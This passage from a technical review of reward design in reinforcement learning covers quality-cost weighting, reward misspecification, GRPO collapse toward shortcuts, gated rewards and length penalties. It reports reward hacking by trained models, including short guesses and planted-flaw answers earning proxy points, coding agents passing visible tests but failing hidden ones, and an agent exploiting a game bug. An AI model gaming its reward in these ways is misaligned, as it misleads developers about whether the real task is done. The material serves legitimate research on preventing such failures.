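A policy can also choose its level of effort at random. If it makes a full effort on four questions out of nine and guesses on the rest, its average cost is 0.5 and its average quality is 0.678, which is better than medium effort at the same cost. Designers who care only about averages therefore lose nothing if the weighted sum never favors medium effort. But two people with the same question may get different treatment, one a careful answer and the other a guess, which is a loss for designers who care about each answer. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives medical treatment as a case in which choosing at random may be inappropriate.

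Lu, Herman and Yu proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the average returns available to randomised policies form a convex set, even in long tasks with many situations. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum, a general property of convex sets that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also derives. Lu and colleagues say this corrects the long-held belief that weighted sums cannot find all such policies.

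In practice the correction helps less than it seems to, because for almost every weight, the optimal policy is at a corner of the set, where it doesn't randomise. In the three-effort example, mixtures are optimal only when *w* is exactly 4/9. At that weight, guessing, full effort and every mixture of the two earn the same reward, so training could end at any of them.

Lu and colleagues solve this by adding a term that rewards randomness, such as the entropy of the policy's choices multiplied by a strength β. For a single choice, the best policy then picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. With β = 0.05 and *w* = 0.44, it makes a full effort on about 40 percent of questions, guesses on 37 percent and makes a medium effort on 22 percent. This removes the jump, but a mixture of full effort and guessing would beat the medium effort. When Lu and colleagues made the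 added term too strong in a simulated hopping task, final performance dropped.

The KL penalty that holds a language model near its reference policy smooths the choice in the same way, except that it favours what the reference already does. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that in this setting, under standard conditions, each weight has a single best policy, which changes continuously but unevenly as the weight changes. In the example of the three efforts, with β = 0.05 and a reference that uses all three equally, raising *w* from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the share of full efforts from 94 to 83 percent, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the share from 55 to 21 percent. A designer who tries evenly spaced weights will therefore see several similar policies and then an abrupt change. Jiang and colleagues instead estimate how far the results have moved along the front and choose the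 next weights so that the results are evenly spaced.

### One weight for easy and hard cases

The same *w* applies to every task, however hard. Suppose a success earns 1 point and the policy solves a hard task one time in ten, at a cost of 1 per attempt. An attempt earns 0.1 − *w* on average and declining earns zero, so the best policy declines the task once *w* exceeds 0.1. An easy task, solved 95 percent of the time at a cost of 0.2, is worth attempting until *w* reaches 4.75.

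Designers may want a policy to treat cases differently. Suppose that half the questions in the three-effort example are easy and half are hard. A guess is right on 90 percent of the easy questions and 10 percent of the hard ones, while full effort is right on 95 and 85 percent, so the averages are still 0.50 and 0.90. Full effort earns more reward than a guess on easy questions only if *w* is below 0.056, but on hard questions it does so up to 0.83. For any weight in between, the best policy guesses on easy questions and works on hard ones, with an average quality of 0.875 at a cost of 0.55. A policy that can tell the two types apart therefore doesn't switch to guessing on every question when *w* passes 0.44.

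When there are many types of question, each has its own switching point, so the averages change in small steps. This may be why some real systems respond smoothly to the weight. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small language models to use tools. A larger weight on tool efficiency reduced both tool calls and accuracy, but the results did not depend on finding a narrow range of weights.

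The formula gives one point for any success, which is a problem when the hard cases matter most. A rare diagnosis counts the same as a routine one, and the policy gives up on it first when *w* rises. Designers can assign larger rewards to important cases, but only if they can identify them in advance. A policy that has given up on a task also stops producing the occasional successes it could learn from.

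### Units, scaling and costs that other people pay

Since *w* is measured in points of quality per unit of cost, its effect depends on the units and on current prices. If *w* is 0.05 points for each cent spent, the cheap model in the running example is the better choice when the expensive one costs ten cents. If the expensive model's price falls to five cents, it becomes the better choice, even though the reward function is unchanged.

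Normalising each component separately makes the exchange rate between quality and cost vary between groups of responses. The effective weight becomes $w\,\sigma_q/\sigma_c$, where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard deviations of quality and cost within the group. If one answer in four is right, $\sigma_q$ is 0.43, so the effective weight is $0.87w$ in a group where $\sigma_c$ is 0.5 but $43w$ in one where it is 0.01. *DVAO* (2026) reports that none of three fixed-weight methods gave an orderly trade-off between accuracy and length as the accuracy weight went from 0.1 to 0.9. One saturated quickly, one was unstable and one fluctuated. The paper's own method, which adapts the scaling to the variance of each component, did better.

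The cost term usually records only what the operator pays. Suppose each wrong answer also does the user harm worth *h* points. The full value of a policy is then

$$q - wc - h(1 - q) = (1 + h)\,q - wc - h$$

which ranks policies as if the weight were *w*/(1 + *h*). With *h* = 1, full effort remains better than guessing until *w* reaches 0.89. For any weight between 0.44 and 0.89, the policy trained on *q* − *wc* guesses, and the users bear a loss larger than the operator's saving. Other omissions have the opposite effect. If users also have to wait while the system works, *w* is too low. A different weight can correct either mistake, because the missing harm depends on a quantity already in the formula. No weight can account for a harm that varies independently of both quality and cost.

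### Nine wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out the first systematic experiments on what such mistakes do to trained policies. They distinguished three kinds:

- Misweighting: the proxy contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. A traffic reward that penalises acceleration too little, for example, puts too low a price on carbon emissions.
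- Ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as average velocity in place of commute time.
- Scope: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets, where the cost falls on people outside the reward.

Pan and colleagues built nine such proxies in four simulated environments: the traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river. In the pandemic simulation, the policy raised, lowered or maintained social restrictions each day. They trained policies on each proxy, varied the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, and scored the results with the true reward.

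| Environment | Kind | Error in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Velocity in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Velocity monitored only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Misweighting | Health cost too small | No | No |
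| Pandemic | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk in place of expense | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweightings lowered the true reward as networks grew. This is consistent with the three-effort example, where every weight from 0 to 0.44 leads to the same choice, so an error within that range changes nothing. But four cases are very few, and the categories overlap, since leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues trained the agent with the Riverraid misweighting for longer, and the true reward also fell after an initial rise. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical reason not to dismiss small weights.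 In its example, the proxy adds a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal. The final goal gives a much larger reward, but collecting it sends the agent back to a long unrewarded stretch, so the agent gets more reward by staying at the intermediate goal forever.

Pan and colleagues call the sudden shifts phase transitions. In each, a somewhat larger network adopted a different strategy and the true reward dropped sharply. When the proxy reward used velocity instead of commute time, small networks let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' version. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before infections were visible. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but caused political damage that the proxy did not include. These jumps resemble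 the one at *w* = 0.44, but here the reward stayed fixed while the network grew. A plausible explanation is that the larger network could learn a strategy that had always scored higher on the proxy.

Other ways of making the agent more capable had similar effects. When cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. More testing for infections, which gave the pandemic policy better information, slightly lowered the true reward. But more capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible and used the game score as the true reward. Agents with larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. A few agents did exploit a bug that kept the plane alive by freezing it at the start of the level.

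The glucose result depends on whose costs are counted. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured the expected expense for a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks lowered the risk but gave so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. The roles were reversed in the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, where the proxy favoured cheap insulin and health suffered. In both experiments, the policy neglected what its reward left out or undervalued, but many people would consider the first policy's treatment better.

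### Capability and warning signs since 2022

Pan and colleagues concluded that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more, and that phase transitions occur with little warning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) later supported the first point in the extreme case, proving in a formal model that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a misspecified proxy does worse than one with suitably limited capabilities.

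Experiments with language models have given more mixed results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but none closed the gap completely, and more search sometimes widened it. A weak model may fail the hidden tests through lack of skill rather than by exploiting the visible ones, so the comparison doesn't directly contradict Pan and colleagues. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the lowest hacking rate among the model sizes and reward designs compared was still 11.9 percent, for a model with 32 billion parameters under the better design. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026)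 found that larger models earned higher scores from a panel of stronger graders, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at every size.

Pan and colleagues tested early-warning detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one task. Later work has had more success predicting when hacking begins during a training run, which is a different question from the network size at which it appears. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that exploitation emerged gradually and that its timing varied widely with the kind of flaw in the grader. *SimHack* (2026) predicts the onset before training starts, and its predictions matched how the onset shifted with model size, learning rate, the number of sampled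 responses and the order of prompts.

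## Why training drifts towards the reward that is easier to earn

A combined reward can train unwanted behavior even when each component measures something the designers want. In the background section's example from Li and colleagues, a small language model trained on correctness plus brevity stopped working through a remainder problem and wrote an eight-token guess. They attribute such collapses to differences in how reliably a model can earn each component. It can write a short answer every time, but it solves a hard problem only sometimes. If brevity and correctness earn the same number of points, short guesses can score higher on average than real attempts.

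### A model with two components

The analysis covers a single prompt and two reward components, each worth zero or one. The main component might be correctness and the secondary one brevity. The policy can respond with a shortcut, an attempt or a blank. Their chances of earning each component are as follows.

| Response | Both | Secondary only | Main only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
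| Attempt | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here η is the chance that one response satisfies both components, and ρ is the rate at which attempts at the main task succeed in the remaining cases.

A rule for combining the components is symmetric if swapping their scores leaves the reward unchanged, as in a plain sum. The theorem covers every symmetric rule in which one success earns more than none and a second success never lowers the reward. Under any such rule, if η and ρ are both below one, GRPO drives the probability of the shortcut to one from any starting policy. The proof assumes that every update equals its expected value, so it ignores sampling noise.

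The proof begins by comparing a shortcut and an attempt that have the same luck. With probability η, both responses earn both components. Otherwise the shortcut earns one component for certain, while the attempt earns one with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time. Under a plain sum, the shortcut's expected reward is therefore higher by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

This is positive even if attempts succeed 99 percent of the time.

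In GRPO, a higher reward never gives a response a lower advantage within its group. Shortcuts therefore have a higher average advantage than attempts at every stage of training, and blanks never have a higher one than attempts. Let $\pi_j$ be the probability of response type *j*, $m_j$ its average advantage and α the step size. The expected change in the parameter that controls its probability is

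$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_j] = \alpha \, \pi_j \, m_j$$

Advantages average zero over the policy's own responses, so blank responses become rarer relative to shortcuts until they disappear. Once only shortcuts and attempts remain, shortcuts earn above-average reward and attempts earn below-average reward, so training increases the share of shortcuts until they dominate.

Early training can look healthy because of the factor $\pi_j$. While blanks are common, attempts also earn more than the average reward, so if the policy makes many more attempts than shortcuts, training at first reinforces the attempts more.

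Li and colleagues work through a case with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. When the rewards are summed, a shortcut earns 1.10 on average and an attempt 1.01. If the true objective weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, an attempt is worth 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.83 and a shortcut 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Training starts from a policy that produces 50 percent blanks, 45 percent attempts and 5 percent shortcuts. The true reward first rises as attempts replace blanks, then falls towards 0.19 as shortcuts replace attempts. After about 10,000 updates, shortcuts make up 99 percent of responses.

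Training on the exact gradient of the expected reward produces the same outcome, so the reward is at fault in this case because its equal weights don't match what the designers want. If their true weights are $w_P$ for the main component and $w_A$ for the secondary one, the outcome counts as hacking only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. If the designers valued brevity as much as correctness, the outcome would be what they wanted.

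Because η is fixed in the model, no response can become better at satisfying both components, whereas a language model might learn to write short correct solutions. The takeover can also be very slow, needing about a million updates when ρ = 0.5, η = 0.8 and the starting policy takes the shortcut 1 percent of the time. The theorem does not cover normalising each component separately. Training that way also ends in shortcuts in the worked case, but with η = 0.2 and the same starting policy, it settles on attempts.

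### Why a small weight may not help

An obvious fix is to give the secondary component less weight. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a short one earns *w* points, and no response can earn both. An attempt then earns ρ on average and a shortcut earns *w*, so attempts have the higher expected reward when *w* is below ρ. Training on the exact gradient follows this threshold, as does Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

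Ordinary GRPO does not follow it. Take a group of eight answers in which none is correct and one is short. The rewards are *w* for the short answer and zero for the other seven, so the mean is *w*/8 and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{7}/8$. The short answer's advantage is

$$\frac{w - w/8}{w\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

When all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is short enough to earn the brevity reward *w*, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65, whether *w* is 0.5 or 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels *w*. A single correct answer among seven long wrong ones gets the same advantage. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the short answer's advantage would be 7*w*/8, which shrinks as *w* does.

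Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight answers contain no correct one.

Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe weight for several success rates (ρ), again with groups of eight. When ρ is at least 0.75, any weight below one leads to attempts. At ρ = 0.5, the limit is 0.52 if the starting policy mostly makes attempts, but 0.29 if it mostly takes shortcuts. At ρ = 0.3, the limit falls to 0.21 for the policy that starts with mostly attempts, while for the one that starts with mostly shortcuts, even a weight of 0.001 leads to shortcuts. At ρ = 0.2 or below, they found no safe weight for either starting policy. The same weight applies to all the training problems, so a few very hard ones can make every weight unsafe.

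This failure has a different cause from the one in the theorem. With ρ = 0.3 and *w* = 0.1, an attempt earns three times as much reward as a shortcut on average, so the reward ranks the two correctly. GRPO can still settle on the shortcut. The resulting behaviour looks like gaming, although a better optimiser would avoid it.

### Experiments on mathematics and code

To test these predictions, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. The main component of the reward was a point for the correct final answer. In one setting, the secondary component was a point for using fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, it was a point for a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5 percent of the problems. The point for negative answers imitates a flaw in a grader.

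The table gives the percentage of answers to held-out problems that were correct at the end of training.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Correctness alone | 31.0 | 31.0 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Equal sum | 11.9 | 2.1 | 20.7 | 3.4 |
| Equal sum, weak KL penalty | 13.5 | 1.7 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
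| Equal sum, strong KL penalty | 7.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Equal sum, Dr. GRPO | 14.4 | 2.6 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | 15.5 | 2.7 | 20.0 | 49.2 |
| Lower of the two scores | 12.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 3.7 |
| Smoothed "both" rule | 12.5 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 3.7 |
| Lagrangian multiplier | 12.7 | 2.5 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| Distance from the Pareto front | 13.7 | 2.3 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| Secondary component dropped at random | 16.6 | 2.8 | 20.3 | 48.8 |
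| Components normalised separately | 13.7 | 2.4 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Gate | 28.2 | 31.4 | 43.8 | 51.0 |

With the brevity reward, every method except the gate and the strong KL penalty produced a model that gave short guesses, often about nine tokens long. The strong KL penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that it learned almost nothing. The guesses were right more often than the untrained models' answers, but the untrained models averaged more than 475 tokens under a limit of 512, so they probably often hit the limit before reaching an answer. The model trained on correctness alone is therefore the better comparison.

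With the negative-answer reward, most methods drove the share of negative answers close to 100 percent. On the 4-billion-parameter model, however, either using a weight of 0.1 or dropping the secondary component in half the groups kept accuracy at 49.2 percent and the share of negative answers at about 4 percent. Both methods failed on the smaller model, where Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that smaller weights only delayed the collapse. The larger model may have done better because it soon solved more problems, leaving fewer groups in which the weight cancels, but the experiments do not isolate this effect.

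The reported rates help distinguish failures caused by the reward from failures caused by training. For the larger model with the brevity reward, the policy trained on the equal sum earned 1.21 points per answer under that sum. The gated policy would have earned 1.14, and the policy trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.70. The equal-sum policy had collapsed, but it was still the best of the three by the reward it was trained on. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, however, the policy trained on the weighted sum earned only 0.28 under it, while the policy trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.47. In this case, training failed to reach a more accurate policy that would have earned more reward.

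Two other results point to a problem with training. The rule that takes the lower of the two scores gives no reward for a short wrong answer, so the theorem does not cover it. But the untrained models gave short correct answers less than 1 percent of the time, and guessing was probably the quickest way to get more of them. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on brevity to bring the share of short answers to 50 percent. Once the share passed that target, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. Accuracy still didn't recover, since a policy that has stopped writing out solutions gives the algorithm none to reinforce.

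The pattern was less uniform on other models. With the negative-answer reward, the equal sum cut the accuracy of two Llama models from about 77 percent to 6 or 7 percent. But with a brevity limit of 128 tokens, several methods kept the Llama models' accuracy between 55 and 62 percent because the models learned to reason within the limit. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters followed the negative-answer reward only late in training. Its accuracy matched that of the model trained on correctness alone for most of the run, then fell to 4.4 percent, a drop that a shorter experiment would have missed.

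Low accuracy can also hide a collapse in reasoning. On problems that were too hard for the smaller Llama model, training on correctness alone reached 20.1 percent accuracy, while training on the equal sum of the rewards reached 17.2 percent with answers of about eight tokens. The model had stopped reasoning, but its accuracy was only slightly lower because it could solve few of the problems even when trained on correctness alone.

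For programming, the main component rewarded passing every test, and the secondary component rewarded short running times. Some programs could be both correct and fast with a limit of 60 milliseconds, but none could with a limit of 3 milliseconds. The researchers scored each model by the share of 185 held-out problems that it solved at least once in four attempts. With the looser limit, training on the equal sum lowered the score from 32.5 to 9.6 percent for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 59.3 to 35.0 percent for the larger. With the tighter limit, the scores were 0 and 10.8 percent, and the models mostly wrote programs that exited immediately. Dr. GRPO and separate normalisation did little better.

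All the secondary rewards were synthetic, and each gave a full point for crossing a threshold. The negative-answer reward is a useful test because it conflicts with correctness on almost every problem, but no designer would want it. The experiments therefore show that these methods can fail badly, but not how often they fail with the rewards that developers normally use. Li and colleagues used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, but combining it with a small weight is also promising because their own analysis suggests that it would respond properly.

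### Making secondary rewards depend on the main one

The remedy they propose, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays the secondary component only when the main one succeeds. Write $r_1$ for the main component, $r_2$ for the secondary one and *b* for the size of the bonus:

$$R = r_1 \, \frac{1 + b \, r_2}{1 + b}$$

With *b* = 1, a wrong answer earns zero whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. In the two-component model, this reverses the theorem's conclusion. If η is below one and attempts sometimes succeed (ρ > 0), training drives the probability of an attempt to one from any starting policy. This is because a response that earns only the secondary component now has the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. In the worked case, attempts reach 99 percent of responses after 395 updates.

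The guarantee assumes that the designers have made the right component the main one. They usually know which it is, but Li and colleagues also offer a way to choose. They train a separate copy of the model on each component for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and make the component that caused the smallest movement the main one. They reason that a shortcut, such as always giving a negative answer, is very rare in the original model, so a copy that adopts it must move a long way.

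The KL divergence between each trained copy and the original model was measured per token on text written by the trained copy, because the original model's text would almost never contain the new shortcut. On this measure, the copies trained on secondary rewards moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. When the divergence was measured on the original model's text instead, the comparison was wrong for the larger Qwen3 model with the brevity reward.

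This method selected correctness in every setting tested, but small movement from the original model is not evidence that a component matters. If a shortcut were already common in that model, training on it could cause less movement than learning to solve the task. The method also requires at least one component with no rare shortcut.

In the mathematics experiments, the gate matched training on correctness alone when the secondary reward was for negative answers. With the brevity reward, it shortened responses by 33 percent for the smaller Qwen3 model and 44 percent for the larger, but lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 6.5 percentage points. The share of answers that were both correct and short rose from 4.3 to 16.4 percent for the smaller model and from 11.8 to 33.2 percent for the larger. In programming, the gate kept the share of problems solved roughly the same and reduced average running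 time from 359 to 307 milliseconds for the smaller model. In one case, the model replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data.

Changing the bonus *b* from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to the smaller model's accuracy, which stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 percent. This fits how GRPO works, since the distance between rewards cancels in a group with only two reward levels. The gate also worked when Li and colleagues rewarded correctness, brevity and negative answers together. The two Qwen3 models reached 25.5 and 45.2 percent accuracy, compared with less than 2 percent under the equal sum.

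A gate does not confine brevity to correct answers. With *b* = 1, 38.6 percent of the smaller model's responses were short and wrong. A short wrong answer earns the same zero as a long one, so nothing discourages the model from also answering briefly on problems that need more work. On the Llama models, the gate lowered accuracy from 76.6 percent to 65.7 and 62.7 percent, only slightly better than the best alternatives.

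The same property affects rewards for saving money. In the running example, a gate that counts cost only when the answer is right would remove the cost penalty from wrong answers. Training would then not discourage the system from sending hopeless questions to the expensive model. Designers who want to limit this spending need a penalty that also applies to wrong answers.

Gates also suit rules that a response must satisfy before its quality matters. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in language models, gives an illegal move the minimum score and evaluates no other term, so the model cannot make up for the illegal move with points from other terms. Legal moves receive a continuous score for quality.

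### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar failure with rewards chosen for practical reasons. The agent, mentioned in the background section, used a language model with 4 billion parameters to search Wikipedia and answer questions. Its reward had five components. The main one was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. A second rewarded answers that used words from the retrieved passages. The other three penalized many tool calls, repeated queries and invalid commands.

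Verma first added all five rewards together. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to about 19.9 percent. The agent relied heavily on the retrieved text in its answers and made about one query per question. Verma describes it as busy but inaccurate, although making so few queries looks more like avoiding the penalty for searching. At step 1,302, its responses became so long that they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

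The replacement reward multiplies the other four components by a gate that opens gradually as the answer improves:

$$R = F + F \, \sigma(F) \, (g - p)$$

Here *F* is the F1 score, *g* is the weighted reward for using retrieved text, *p* is the sum of the weighted penalties and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The multiplier $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when *F* is 0.5 and 0.73 when *F* is 1.

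Verma prefers a gradual gate to an on-off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't require this, since it uses the reward's value without differentiating it. A gradual gate is still useful because a partly correct answer can earn some credit for good searching.

According to Verma, the gate stopped the agent from gaming the reward, but the lack of a gate cannot fully explain the original breakdown. In follow-up runs without the gate but with the rest of the final training recipe, the agent did worse but did not collapse. Training on F1 alone did lead to collapse, after the agent began making excessive tool calls, so the secondary rewards were useful. Of the changes to the reward's structure, fixing the weights in the gate led to the worst performance.

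Verma did not finish the runs that would show how much each secondary component mattered. The run without the reward for using retrieved text ran out of memory at step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the one without the repetition penalty had not started.

The initial evaluations were also small. Verma chose among versions of the agent using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on each. One version's score on a trivia dataset fell from 66.7 percent to 55.6 percent when Verma tested it on 500 questions, and a later test gave 44.0 percent. Two larger evaluations of the final agent gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 percent. The search agent is a useful example of a rising training score hiding a loss of accuracy, but it is only weak evidence about how much a gate helps.

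### When the model never solves the main task

When a group contains no correct answer, training on a weighted sum can lead the model to take a shortcut. A gate avoids this by giving every response zero, but then the model learns nothing from the group. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, about 92 percent of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. If it never solves the problem, the gated reward from that problem never changes the policy, which is known as the cold-start problem.

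Verma saw the same loss of signal under a plain correctness reward. A 32-billion-parameter model, training on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem, learned nothing on about 70 percent of its steps. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the average reward on the other steps was 0.48. The model was learning only from those steps, which contained both right and wrong answers.

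When the main task is hard, designers often add easier rewards, commonly a point for putting the answer in the required format. Verma warns that if correct answers are too hard for the model, it can learn the format perfectly while its accuracy stays near zero. Awarding the format point only when the answer is correct removes that incentive, but it also removes the only reward the model could earn.

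The models trained with the gates described above could earn some reward from the start. The Qwen3 models already answered about 5 to 7 percent of the mathematics problems correctly before training, and the search agent earned partial credit through F1. Verma recommends getting a model to a similar point before using a gate, by training it on worked examples, starting with easier problems or giving partial credit.

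For multi-step tasks, Verma suggests deciding separately when each reward should apply. Penalties for unsafe actions, invalid commands and endless repetition should apply even when the task fails. Rewards for progress should depend on a check of the result, such as whether a form contains the correct value. Otherwise, an agent could earn points by clicking on fields without completing anything. Rewards for efficiency should usually apply only after success, or at least after verified progress. These rules are practical advice, and Verma's own coding agent shows that they may not be enough. After several changes to its reward and training, the model trained stably for 146 steps but did not improve at fixing software bugs. Verma concluded that the tasks were too hard for a model of its size.

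*VeriGate* (2026) reverses the usual gate by using a process reward model, a learned scorer that rates individual steps of reasoning, only when checking the final answers gives GRPO nothing to learn from. In groups with both right and wrong answers, correctness alone determines the update, so the easier reward has no effect. When the researchers trained a model on the scorer's ratings alone, those ratings rose quickly while correctness barely improved. With the reversed gate, the two rose more closely together. The policy can still learn to exploit the scorer in groups with no correct answer, but it loses that opportunity on each problem once it begins to produce both right and wrong answers.

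## Penalties on length and tool use in language models

Li and colleagues gave their models a full point for any answer under 200 tokens. Developers usually give length less weight than that, but they have good reason to penalize it. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and its operator pays for every token. A correctness reward gives a right answer one point whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000, so it doesn't discourage padding.

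Some of a model's reasoning is unnecessary. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, interrupted a 7-billion-parameter model partway through its reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and made it answer immediately. Of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning, the model still solved over 90 percent when stopped three-quarters of the way through, about three-quarters when stopped halfway, and nearly half when stopped a quarter of the way through. It also solved some problems that it had previously got wrong. Designers want a length penalty to remove only the unnecessary reasoning, but a token count doesn't show where that reasoning begins.

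### Four penalty formulas

Let *q* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* the length of the response and *w* the weight on length. The linear penalty charges the same amount for every token, up to a maximum length $L_{\max}$:

$$R = q - w\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

A second formula compares each response with the rest of its group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, give the version used for the Kimi 1.5 model:

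$$R = q + w s, \qquad s = 0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}} - L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

A wrong answer receives *s* only when *s* is negative, so it can lose points for length but can't gain any for brevity. The third formula sets a target length and adds a bonus to responses that stay within it. The fourth, truncation, stops the response at a limit and gives zero to any response that is unfinished.

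The table applies these formulas to a group of four responses, with a maximum of 8,000 tokens and a target or limit of 4,000.

| Response | Linear, *w* = 0.3 | Relative, *w* = 1 | Target, bonus 0.3 | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.93 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.19 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0 |

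The first three formulas give a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long wrong one. Truncation gives all wrong answers the same reward, but it also counts a long right answer as wrong. Many designers apply the first three formulas only to right answers, so that a wrong answer gains nothing by being short.

### Short guesses and long failures

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on correctness alone, and then with each of two length rewards added. Training on correctness alone gave 15.9 percent accuracy across five benchmarks, with 697 tokens per answer. Adding the relative length reward gave 13.3 percent with 98 tokens, and adding a reward that varied with length along a cosine curve gave 9.5 percent with nine tokens. This last model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 28.8 to 10.0 percent, but it still scored 25.8 percent on a four-choice science test, about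 what guessing would score.

Responses can also collapse in length even without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO gradually stopped writing out any reasoning. The paper's full method also rewarded individual reasoning steps and used a length penalty, without which responses grew without bound.

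Answers can get longer under a length penalty. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the linear formula with *w* = 1, penalising length in right and wrong answers alike. At first, responses shortened and accuracy held. Then average length rose again, mostly because wrong answers were getting longer. Since the reward favoured shorter answers, this was a failure of training rather than specification gaming. He and colleagues conjecture that continued pressure to shorten answers damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, so it produced incoherent text on more and more questions. When they rewarded length instead, the model did game the reward, increasingly using its extra tokens to repeat itself later in training.

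### Diluted baselines and uneven difficulty

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, blame two faults in the way length penalties combine with group-based training. They analyse a linear penalty that applies only to right answers, while wrong answers earn zero. Let *p* be the share of right answers in the group and $\bar L$ their average length. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a right answer is

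$$A_i = (1 - p) - \frac{w}{L_{\max}}\left(L_i - p\,\bar L\right)$$

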